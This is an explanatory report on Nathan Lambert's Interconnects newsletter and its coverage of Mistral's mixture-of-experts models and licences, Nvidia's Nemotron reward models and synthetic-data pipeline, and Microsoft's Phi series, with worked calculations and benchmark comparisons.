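# Interconnects on Mistral, Nvidia Nemotron and Microsoft Phi

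## The newsletter, its author and the three developers

Interconnects is a newsletter about how developers train large language models, which ones they release, and on what terms. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, founded it and writes most of it. It began as a hobby, and he committed to writing it weekly soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It now has more than 300 posts.

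Much of that writing concerns open-weight models. A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or retrain it for their own purposes. Three of these developers are the French company Mistral, the chip maker Nvidia, with its Nemotron models, and Microsoft, with its Phi models. Mistral made its name with a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, and one question is what the model's design and licence let other people do. Nvidia has released reward models, which score the answers of other models, and a similar question is how outsiders can use them. The Phi models did remarkably well on exams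 after training on text that resembled exam material, and people still dispute how much such scores show.

Subscribers receive one to three posts a week, mostly essays, including reviews of new models. Interconnects describes its "artifacts" series, which goes to paying readers, as monthly round-ups of open models and datasets. It also publishes long interviews. The list in Interconnects' *Interviews* includes an hour with Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, from February 2026, on why the company builds open models. From December 2024 onwards, the list includes nobody from Mistral or Microsoft. Lambert also records podcasts with Florian Brand, who specialises in evaluating models and works at Prime Intellect, a company whose business is based on open models. Their podcasts became monthly in December 2026.

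### Open weights, base models and borrowed data

"Open" can mean several things. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserved "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, which users can download and run without being able to inspect its training data. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is fully open, so a sceptic can check whether its training text contains the questions from a test it did well on. Lambert's main example of a model in between was Nemotron, because Nvidia publishes much of its training data but not all. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, also recommends treating openness as a gradient, with the licence and the cost of running the model as factors alongside access to data.

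Models also differ in their stage of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. If asked "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with another quiz question, because web pages often do, whereas a post-trained model answers "Paris". *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for turning a base model into a post-trained one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better; the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as sums or code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Post-training used to be a fairly light finishing step, but according to *My recent talks on the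 state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026), it became the main way to improve frontier models in only 18 months.

Models can also write the examples for either stage. Synthetic data is training text written by a model. For example, a developer might ask a large model for ten thousand short programming lessons, each with an exercise and a solution, and train a small model on the result. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. An early example is Zephyr-Beta, an assistant that Lambert helped build while at the company Hugging Face. The team trained Mistral's first base model on conversations that ChatGPT had written. The two ideas overlap heavily, but synthetic data refers to the source of the text, while distillation refers to the transfer of ability between models.

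### Lambert's career and interests

Lambert began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 to work on microscopic mechanical devices, decided on arrival that he should be working on AI instead, and had some trouble finding a supervisor. He tells the story in *Farewell Ai2*, his June 2026 Interconnects post on leaving the institute. He joined Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, in May 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote an explanation of RLHF that spread widely, and the company had him form an RLHF team. He moved to Ai2 in October 2023.

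There he made RewardBench, by his account the first evaluation for reward models, and came to lead post-training. One of his favourite projects was Tülu 3, in the autumn of 2024, in which the team tried to post-train the base model of Meta's Llama 3 better than Meta had. Both sides started from the same weights, so their post-training could be compared cleanly. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 followed. In the farewell post he conceded that Ai2's models were "far from the frontier in performance", even against others of their size, and said their value lay in the published recipes that other researchers could build on. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a new non-profit for open research on post-training.

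Lambert therefore has a stake in how these three companies fare. Olmo and Tülu competed with their models for the attention of the same researchers and engineers. He leads the benchmark on which Nvidia's reward models were ranked, and a benchmark gains standing when large companies compete on it. Nvidia also invested in Ai2 while he worked there. GeekWire reported that Ali Farhadi cited the investment among the results of the institute's work when he stepped down as its chief executive. Through the ATOM Project, Lambert is assembling a coalition for open models made in America, which gives him a reason to want Nvidia in particular to succeed. Since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, an American developer of open models, and to Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies. He discloses both posts on the newsletter's site, where he also says that he takes no advertising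 and invests only in index funds.

These interests sometimes conflict, since Lambert has reason to underrate Nemotron as a rival and to overrate it as a campaigner for American models. His more consistent bias is probably towards openness, which he regards as good for safety and science and has made his career. His judgements of how useful a release is to other researchers may therefore be somewhat too favourable. When he explains how training works, he has the advantage of having done it, and readers can check most of his claims against the developers' papers.

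### Mistral, Nvidia and Microsoft

Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the start-up Mistral in Paris in 2023. It released Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, that September and the sparse model Mixtral in December. Lambert's Harvard lecture includes an 18-entry timeline of key open-weight models, from Meta's first LLaMA in February 2023 to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Mistral 7B and Mixtral are both on it, but no later Mistral model is. The company still releases weights, and its current large model is Mistral Large 4.

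Nvidia designs most of the chips on which other companies train and run their models, and its own Nemotron models are a sideline. The chip business gives it an unusual reason to hand out models. In November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang resigned, Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that the Nemotron project had the right ambition and strong people but had not yet delivered enough to call its mission accomplished. Nvidia has announced the next model, Nemotron 4 Super, for the first quarter of 2027.

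Microsoft's research division started the Phi series in June 2023 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs. Later models stayed small, and Phi-4, released at the end of 2024, had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft used the series to test whether carefully chosen and synthetic training text could make up for a lack of size. The company was also a principal backer of OpenAI and sold access to OpenAI's much larger models, so its AI business never depended on Phi.

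"Mid-sized" describes these developers' place among builders of open-weight models, though Nvidia and Microsoft are among the most valuable companies in the world. The developers have far more money and computing power than a university group or a non-profit such as Ai2, but Lambert's timeline includes neither Nemotron nor Phi, and nearly all its entries since early 2025 are Chinese.

### How far open models trail closed ones

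People arguing in 2023 and 2024 about which model was better usually cited two scores, from MMLU and Chatbot Arena. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A typical question gives a few facts about a contract and asks which of four statements about it is correct, so a model that guesses blindly gets 25%. Developers can drill a model on the knowledge it tests. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, such as one for a polite email refusing an invitation, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one. Visitors vote for whatever they like, including length and charm. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which a lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time.

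Current indices lean towards longer tasks. The best known is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Its fifth version, from October 2026, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category. Because a score on such an index means little to an outsider, Lambert converts it into time. Lambert (2026) explained the method in *Podcast #21*, the episode of 2 December. He plots the record score among closed models against the date, then finds the most recent record-holder that the open-weight model beats. The lag is the time since that closed model came out.

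The occasion was Ergo, an open-weight model of roughly a trillion parameters that Amazon had released the day before. It scored about 38 on the index, and Lambert put it six months behind, saying it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The lag may be slightly longer. Lambert counted back to early June, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was using GPT-5.5 as a reference point in a finding that its *Open-weight models* page dates to 29 May.) He said the best Chinese open-weight models have usually trailed by four to six months and the best American ones by eight to nine. Ergo is thus the first American model within the Chinese range, though at the six-month end. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is still the highest-scoring open-weight model, in the low 40s.

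The lag this method gives depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Suppose closed models set records of 30 in January, 36 in June and 42 in September, and an open-weight model scores 38 in December. It has beaten the June model, so Lambert's rule puts it six months behind. But no closed model had reached 38 before September, so measuring from the first closed model to reach that score gives a lag of three months. With only a few record-setting releases a year, the choice of rule can matter as much as the quality of the model. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, although its developer will have had the model for some time before that. This may partly explain why Lambert, in *Interconnects* in April 2026, gave a much wider range, 6 to 18 months, for the delay between a capability existing inside a closed lab and someone reproducing it in the open.

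Epoch AI's finding is a useful check because it rests on a different index. From January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, in line with the shorter end of Lambert's range for Chinese models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong analysing 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train towards the tests they can see. Lambert partly agrees. Interconnects has presumed that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American closed labs do, but has called it "naive and incorrect" to attribute their standing to that alone. He also distrusts private tests, because outsiders can't find the mistakes in them.

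The lag also varies by subject. Amazon's announcement of Ergo (2026) compared open and closed models on several tests, four of which appear below. The last consists of Amazon's own software tasks, which the company says it kept out of training.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding) | AutomationBench-AA (office tasks) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
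| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 69.2 | 47.3 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |

Kimi and Ergo are ahead of the current closed models on the first two tests, so there is no lag to measure there. Both are far behind on the science test. Kimi leads Opus 5.5 by almost seven points on DeepSWE but trails it by nearly 27 on the private tasks, which it cannot have been trained on. The LessWrong analysis shows the same pattern. However, Amazon chose the private tasks and had a strong incentive to choose ones that suit Ergo.

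Of the three developers, only Mistral appears in these comparisons, and Mistral Large 4 is behind the other open-weight models in the table on every test. Lambert's chart of the lag leaves Mistral out because he tracks only the best American and the best Chinese model, and Mistral is French.

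## Mistral: mixture of experts and the terms of release

On Friday 8 December 2023 Mistral posted a torrent link from which anyone could download a new model, Mixtral 8x7B. It was a mixture of experts (MoE), a design that many large labs already used but few people outside them had worked with. Within days Lambert published what he called an emergency post on Interconnects, and said he was only just beginning to understand the design himself.

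### How Mixtral processes a token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside Mixtral, each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers revise that list in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens, followed by a feedforward part, which processes each token on its own and contains most of the weights. An ordinary, or "dense", model sends every token through the same feedforward block. Each layer of Mixtral has eight such blocks, called experts, and each token goes through two of them.

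A small component called the router picks the two. The calculation, from Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, is:

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{7} G(x)_i \cdot E_i(x), \qquad G(x) = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))$$

Here x is the token's list of numbers, E_i(x) is expert i's output for that token, and W_g is the router's trained weights. Multiplying x by W_g gives eight scores, one per expert. Top2 keeps the two highest, and softmax turns them into positive fractions that add up to one. Suppose expert 3 scores 2.0, expert 6 scores 1.0 and the others score less. The layer's output is then 73% of expert 3's output plus 27% of expert 6's, and the model doesn't run the other six experts. The next layer has its own router and eight experts, so the same token may take a different route there.

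Jiang and colleagues counted which experts handled which kinds of text and found, to their surprise, that the experts hardly specialized by subject, despite their name. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy went to the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns they did find were closer to grammar. For example, the indentation in computer code kept going to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

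### Why eight times seven makes 47

The name suggests eight models of seven billion parameters, or 56 billion in all. The real total is 46.7 billion, and the published dimensions show why. Each expert consists of three linear layers, as *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, and in Mixtral each of these is a grid of 4,096 by 14,336 weights. Three grids make 176 million parameters per expert. The rest follows by multiplication:

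| Part of the model | Calculation | Total (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 176.2 million × 32 layers × 8 (or 2) | 45.1 | 11.3 |
| Attention | 41.9 million × 32 layers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Input and output vocabulary | 32,000 tokens × 4,096 × 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Routers and other small parts | | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Whole model | | 46.7 | 12.9 |

Mixtral has eight feedforward blocks, or experts, per layer, but they share the rest of the model. Mistral 7B has the same dimensions with one feedforward block per layer and 7.2 billion parameters, so eight separate copies would need 57.9 billion. Mixtral needs only 46.7 billion because it stores the 1.6 billion attention and vocabulary parameters once instead of eight times, which saves 11.2 billion. The total confused people at the time. Lambert's post opens with "about 52 billion" before quoting Mistral's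 figure of 46.7 billion.

The model uses 12.9 billion parameters to compute each token, but the next token may need any of the experts, so the whole model has to be in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that takes 93 gigabytes, too much for one of the 80-gigabyte cards that most AI companies were using in 2023. A dense model with 12.9 billion parameters would need 26 gigabytes.

In return, Mixtral was about as good as a much larger model. It scored 70.6% on MMLU, against 69.9% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which uses more than five times as many parameters per token. It led by much more in programming (60.7% against 49.8% on a test of short Python tasks) and in competition mathematics (28.4% against 13.8%). However, later tests with new maths questions showed signs of overfitting in Mistral's models. Llama was slightly ahead on some tests of common sense and general knowledge, so Jiang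 and colleagues exaggerated a little when they wrote that Mixtral matched or beat Llama on all benchmarks.

Lambert had warned that blind votes between chat answers, not exam scores, would settle the comparison with ChatGPT. Two weeks after the release, the version of Mixtral trained for chat had 1121 points on Chatbot Arena, and the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1117. A four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of the time, so the two were level. GPT-4 Turbo had 1243 points and would have won about two thirds of its contests with Mixtral.

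### Lambert's reading of the release

Lambert's main point was that an MoE model runs faster but needs more memory, and that this tradeoff suits companies that serve many requests at once on expensive hardware. He was less sure that it suits someone running the model at home for a single conversation.

The arithmetic supports him. Before a chip can use weights, it has to fetch them from its memory, and for a single conversation this fetching takes most of the time. Mixtral fetches two experts per layer for each token, so it is about as fast as a dense model of 12.9 billion parameters. If eight people use it at once and their tokens are assigned to experts at random, they will need about seven of the eight experts in each layer. The chip then fetches some 42 billion parameters to produce eight tokens, compared with 12.9 billion for the dense model. With several hundred users the disadvantage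 fades, because each fetched expert processes dozens of tokens and calculation becomes the bottleneck instead. In the launch post Lambert quoted, Mistral promised the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model without this qualification. Mistral was more careful in its later paper, which described memory use as proportional to all 47 billion parameters and recommended the design for large batches of requests.

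Lambert wondered whether a home user could get round the memory problem by keeping most experts in ordinary computer memory and swapping them onto the graphics card as needed, but he didn't know how fast that would be. One token uses 64 experts across the 32 layers, or about 22 gigabytes of weights. A typical connection to a graphics card carried about 25 gigabytes a second, so swapping them all would take nearly a second per token. Consecutive tokens share experts more often than chance would predict, which would save some loading, but not enough for comfortable use.

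Compression was more promising, since at four bits per parameter Mixtral shrinks to about 23 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Lambert also relayed a hypothesis from a Discord server that it could shrink to 4 gigabytes, but that would leave less than 0.7 bits per parameter. He was sceptical of the conclusion people drew from this hypothesis, that Mixtral would be easier to fine-tune at home than a 7B model. His own team had found that the fine-tuning methods used on compressed models did not match full fine-tuning.

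Lambert attributed Mistral's reputation mostly to "velocity". Mistral 7B and Mixtral both came out between Llama 2, in July 2023, and Llama 3, in April 2024, so for months Mistral's new models competed with an old one from Meta. He guessed that Meta had already finished training the next Llama and was testing its safety. If so, part of Mistral's apparent lead in skill came from releasing its models sooner.

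The speed created a security risk, which Lambert also pointed out. Mistral released the weights on a Friday, and the standard software could not run them until the following Monday. Over the weekend people uploaded their own copies to Hugging Face, along with code to make them work. Others ran these with a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets a downloaded model execute whatever program comes with it, so anyone could have spread malicious code this way. Lambert blamed the torrent, while admitting that he might need to learn more about how safe torrents are, but the danger came from releasing weights without official code. The torrent itself was probably the safest step, since the software checks each piece of the download against a fingerprint in the original link.

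Developers have since largely fixed this. Florian Brand said on the Interconnects podcast in October 2026 that working software and hosting now usually arrive on the day of release. He also noticed that developers had begun selling access to a model for a few weeks before publishing its weights. Mistral did this that month with Mistral Large 4. It opened a paid preview on 6 October and released the weights on the 29th, after more training had raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28% to 41%.

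### Was Mixtral built from copies of Mistral 7B?

Soon after the release, someone on Twitter showed that Mixtral's weights correlated strongly with those of Mistral 7B, and suggested that Mistral had combined eight copies of the old model and trained the result a little more. Lambert didn't believe it and wrote that he hadn't "seen anything in the literature to indicate that is possible".

In December 2022 Aran Komatsuzaki and colleagues, most of them at Google, had already published a method called sparse upcycling. They took a trained dense model, copied its feedforward block into every expert, added an untrained router and resumed training. After extra training that used about half as much compute as the dense model's original training, the upcycled models clearly beat their dense originals. They also beat MoE models trained from scratch with as much compute as the original dense training.

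Mixtral's formula shows why this can work. The router's two fractions always add up to one, so if all eight experts are identical, the layer outputs exactly what a single block would. A Mixtral assembled from copies would therefore start out as good as Mistral 7B, whatever the untrained router chose. The experts would then diverge because each trains on different tokens. Mixtral also has the same dimensions as Mistral 7B, so the copies would fit without adjustment.

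Lambert's evidence against upcycling was that Mistral's launch post described the model as pretrained on web data, with experts and routers trained at the same time. But upcycling also trains them at the same time, so the description is consistent with upcycling too. He suggested instead that Mistral had reused its dataset and training software. That would make the two models behave alike, but it would not normally make their weights correlate. The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, and training runs from different random starting points produce different orders, even with identical data. A strong correlation between the weights suggests that the two models had a common starting point, and upcycling is the simplest way to get one.

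Lambert was right to reject the idea that Mixtral was made from copies of Mistral 7B with only a little fine-tuning, since that would not have produced a rival to Llama 2 70B. He was wrong about the literature, and probably about Mixtral's origin. Mistral's paper describes the finished design but not how the experts were initialized.

### MoE since Mixtral

Lambert ended his post by inviting readers to guess whether Llama 3 would be an MoE model. Llama 3 was dense, but Meta switched to MoE with Llama 4 in 2025, and by then most of the leading Chinese developers had switched. In December 2026 he described Amazon's Ergo, an MoE model with 1.1 trillion parameters, as having "a fairly standard architecture".

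The new models are also much sparser. Mixtral uses 28% of its parameters for each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model, and Mistral Large 4 uses about 50 billion of a trillion, so both are near 5%. (Mistral's preview announcement gave 49 billion for Large 4, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gave 52. The higher figure includes the input and output vocabulary.)

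The trade-off that Lambert described has therefore become more extreme. Large 4 is fast for its size, but the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, and even the compressed version needs four. Most people who may legally download it can't run it themselves and have to rent it from a company that hosts models, so the licence terms for hosting companies matter far more than they did for Mistral 7B.

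### Four kinds of licence

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work without paying, as long as they keep the legal notices. A cloud company could therefore sell access to Mixtral without paying Mistral, and Nvidia could use Mixtral to generate training data for Nemotron.

A research-only licence makes the weights public but forbids commercial use. A university can study the model, while a bank that wants to use it for customer service has to buy a separate licence.

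Revenue-gated licences are free for businesses below a certain revenue. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), requires a company that sells access to models to get a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) reported that Ergo's licence has the same threshold for companies that sell access to it. Firms can still run Ergo internally or build it into a product for free.

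The fourth option is to keep the model closed and sell access to it.

### Mistral's changes of course

Mistral has used nearly all of these. The company released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, but in the same week it began selling access to a stronger model, Mistral Medium, without releasing its weights. Lambert cautioned readers that Mistral might not release everything, because "they do need to make money after all".

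In February 2024 Mistral launched its best model so far, Mistral Large, as a closed model. On the same day it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested about €15 million and would sell the model through its Azure cloud. Many of Mistral's admirers felt let down. Large 2 followed in July 2024 with public weights and a research-only licence. In January 2025 Mistral released Mistral Small 3 under Apache 2.0 and said it would gradually drop the research licence for its general-purpose models. It kept some models closed, including Mistral Medium 3 that May, but released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

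When Large 4 appeared in preview in October 2026, its licence was unknown. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, notes that the announcement used "open-weight" six times while the licence column in Mistral's documentation read "Coming soon". The licence was released with the weights, and KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes this Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License as a modified version of MIT, a standard open-source licence. Most companies can use, alter and share the model freely, including for profit. A company that runs a "model as a service" business, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

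| Model | Date | Licence | Commercial use in-house | Selling hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Apache 2.0 | free | free |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | closed | no weights | no weights |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | research-only | needs a paid licence | needs a paid licence |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | free | free |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | custom | free for most companies | needs a separate licence |

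Unlike Moonshot and Amazon, Mistral set no revenue threshold, so a two-person hosting start-up needs permission just as a giant cloud company does. Makers of ordinary products get simpler terms than Moonshot's, which require very large products to display the model's name. KIberblick found the definition of hosting vague, because a service counts as hosting if customers have "meaningful" control over what goes into the model, and the licence doesn't define that word. A fixed button that summarises a contract is clearly allowed, but a legal assistant into which lawyers can type anything might not be.

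The clause also fits awkwardly with Mistral's sales pitch. Mistral presents Large 4 as a way for European organisations to control their own AI, and promised when announcing the weights that they could own and customise it. That is true of an organisation with its own data centre, but one that rents from a European hosting company depends on whether Mistral has licensed that company.

### The argument over restrictive licences

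Little of the newsletter's early coverage of these changes is free to read. Lambert (2024) promised "many Mistral models" in the title of *Artifacts Log 3*, published three weeks after Large 2 came out, but only paying subscribers can read the section on them, and the free part does not discuss Mistral's licences.

Lambert's position was clearer by May 2025. In a passage that Willison quoted on his weblog, he argued that company IT departments are more likely to reject a model the more restrictive its licence is. He saw a large opportunity for developers with permissive licences and gave Mistral, Microsoft's Phi and his own Olmo as examples, admitting his bias about Olmo. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because download figures don't show which models legal teams have rejected.

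The sharpest criticism came from Brand, on the podcast of 2 December 2026. He recalled that developers had moved to open licences after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but said they were now moving to revenue-gated ones, which he called "two steps backwards". He gave Ergo as an example. He couldn't imagine the extra revenue mattering to Amazon, which already earns so much, but said that Amazon and every potential customer would have to deal with the legal work.

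Lambert was more tentative. He wanted to hear from the developers whether these licences were bringing in money, since that would decide whether they last. He thought Amazon was mainly trying to serve its existing customers, and contrasted it with Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines, which release models on much more open terms.

Brand's argument is strong against Amazon and weaker against Mistral, which has no trillion-dollar business to fall back on. If Mistral pays to train a model, a cloud company can sell it more cheaply because it has no training costs to recover. The Apache licence gives Mistral no way to stop this, and with a model as large as Large 4, most of the money is in hosting. A clause aimed at hosting companies protects that income and doesn't affect most other users. It is far less restrictive than the research licence on Large 2.

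Such clauses reduce competition. Normally several companies host an open-weight model and undercut one another, but AI Founders pointed out that Ergo's licence gives Amazon control over that competition. Kimi K3 may be an example of reduced competition, since Willison found seven companies offering it in July 2026, most of them at exactly Moonshot's own price. Demand for chips could also explain the matching prices. Lambert argued in November 2026 that hosts of open models generally face little pressure on their margins because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so many of the available chips. If he is right, an Apache licence would not have made Kimi K3 much cheaper this year, though it would make more difference once chips are plentiful.

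Mistral has long defended its paid products by saying that they fund the free ones. After the Microsoft deal, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that commercial sales would pay for expensive research and that the company would keep both an open and a paid range. It has kept both, and the open range now includes its largest model. But investors have also paid for much of the research, including through a round of about $400 million that Mistral announced in the week of Mixtral's release, so it is hard to say how much sales contributed.

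Some critics object even to the Apache releases because Mistral didn't include the training data. By Lambert's definition too, Mistral's models are open-weight but not open source. The dispute over Mixtral's origin illustrates the difference. Anyone could download all 46.7 billion parameters, study them and sell the results, but three years later outsiders still have to infer from correlations how Mistral made them. Lambert also mentioned rumours that Mistral had trained its models on text written by GPT-4, which outsiders can't confirm or rule out from the weights either. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report for Large 4.

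## Nvidia's Nemotron: reward models and the reasons for releasing them

Nvidia was an early user of Mixtral's permissive licence. It used Mixtral to generate the first batch of post-training data for Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model with seven times as many parameters, released in June 2024. Nvidia also published the recipe, a set of human ratings, and a reward model, which scores other models' answers. Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, remove bad training examples, or train a new model by reinforcement learning. Later research suggests that a reward model taken from another company is much more reliable for picking answers than for reinforcement learning.

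### Two ways to train a reward model

Reinforcement learning requires a judgement of every answer a model tries, and people could not supply nearly that many. Nvidia therefore paid people to judge a small set of answers and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. To build a reward model, engineers start with an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small one that outputs scores.

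In regression, the model learns to predict the ratings themselves. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 Americans rated answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and about half of all ratings failed the quality checks. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

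Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is short and correct and has a helpfulness rating of 4. Answer B is longer, contains a mistake, and has a rating of 2. A half-trained model predicts 3.2 for A and 2.9 for B. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.81, and training adjusts the weights to reduce these errors.

The Bradley–Terry method, which two statisticians published in 1952, needs only comparisons. Annotators say which answer is better, the model gives each answer a reward r, and a formula turns the gap between the rewards into a probability:

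$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P(A \text{ beats } B)$$

With rewards of 3.2 and 2.9, A has a 57% chance of winning and the loss is 0.55. If training widens the gap to 2 points, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Rewards of 103.2 and 102.9 would also give 57%, so a Bradley–Terry reward is meaningful only in comparison with another. A regression score can be interpreted by itself because 3 stands for "mostly helpful" on the annotators' scale. A developer can therefore discard every answer that scores below 3, but can use Bradley–Terry rewards only to rank answers to the same prompt.

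*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to compare the two methods, Bradley–Terry and regression, on matching data. It released comparisons of the same pairs of answers, in which annotators also recorded whether the better answer was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). The best Bradley–Terry version multiplied the loss by this number, so that clear-cut pairs had more influence. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, effectively the same as the 93.0% for regression on helpfulness alone.

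The two methods worked better together. The team trained a model by regression on helpfulness, then trained it further with the Bradley–Terry loss, which raised the score to 93.7%. Finally, they multiplied the change in the weights from the second stage by 1.52, which raised the score to 94.1%. The result was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

Nvidia had argued, plausibly, that rating verbosity separately stops a reward model from treating length as a sign of quality. But the model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%, slightly less than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

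### The Nemotron-4 340B pipeline

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how models generated over 98% of the post-training data. Nvidia first created prompts by having Mixtral generate broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about each one. The first questions were usually too short, so Mixtral rewrote them with more detail. Nvidia also used lists of 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematical ones to generate technical problems. Some prompts also specified a format, such as an answer in three paragraphs, and others came from real conversations with chatbots.

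A model then wrote three-turn dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. Nvidia gave the simulated users different personalities and deleted their pleasantries, since real users seldom thank a chatbot. The reward model scored each dialogue, and Nvidia discarded those that scored below a threshold.

For preference tuning, Nvidia had several models answer the same prompt. Where a program could check the answers, as in mathematics, a correct one became the preferred example and an incorrect one the rejected example. For other prompts, Nvidia first used a general language model as the judge, then switched to its reward model, which picked the better answer in 87% of RewardBench's hard chat cases, against 54% for the language model.

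Nvidia trained an early version of Nemotron on data generated by Mixtral. That version surpassed Mixtral, and Nvidia then repeated the whole process, using it to generate the training data for the next version.

The main training stages used 800,000 coding examples, 200,000 general ones, and preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, but these had a disproportionately large influence because half of them trained the reward model that helped select the rest of the training data.

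Nvidia chose Mixtral for the first round because it was strong and had a permissive licence. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data* (June 2024) that academics and hobbyists could train on GPT-4's answers without much fear of a lawsuit, but a company like Nvidia had to use permissively licensed models or its own. HelpSteer2 used real users' questions from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from an in-house model.

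Mistral's later licences made this harder. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia needed a contract with Mistral to use and publish answers from Mistral Large 2, which had a research-only licence.

### Lambert's reading of the Nemotron report

Lambert wrote that the "entire paper" was about training a very good reward model to use as a data filter. This is an exaggeration, since the report also covers pretraining, writing prompts and a new preference-tuning method, but the reward model does connect the stages. It filtered the dialogues, ranked the answers and chose good examples for preference tuning. In the last stage, it also measured how much better one answer was than another, so that training didn't push the model away from an answer that was only slightly worse. Three rounds of this stage raised the share of prompts on which the model followed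 every formatting instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%. Nvidia's stage-by-stage results don't separate the filter's contribution from everything else.

He also thought it was time to stop being sceptical about weak-to-strong generalization, the idea that a weaker model's output can train a stronger one. His evidence was Nvidia's finding that the teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student". The early Nemotron surpassed Mixtral after training on Mixtral's data, but Nvidia also reports that Nemotron's base model was already better than Mixtral's. Post-training mostly teaches a base model to use what it learned in pretraining, so a better base model could well surpass its teacher.

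Both the base model and the data improved in the second round, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A stronger test would be to train the same base model on Mixtral's data and on data from a better teacher, then compare the resulting models. Nemotron is good evidence that a weak teacher can be useful, but not that a weak teacher's data is nearly as good as a strong teacher's.

### RewardBench and its successor

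*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a case right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. A coding case might pair a working program with a copy that contains a bug. In some of the hard chat cases, the worse answer is polished but answers a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. The remaining categories are ordinary chat, safety and mathematics.

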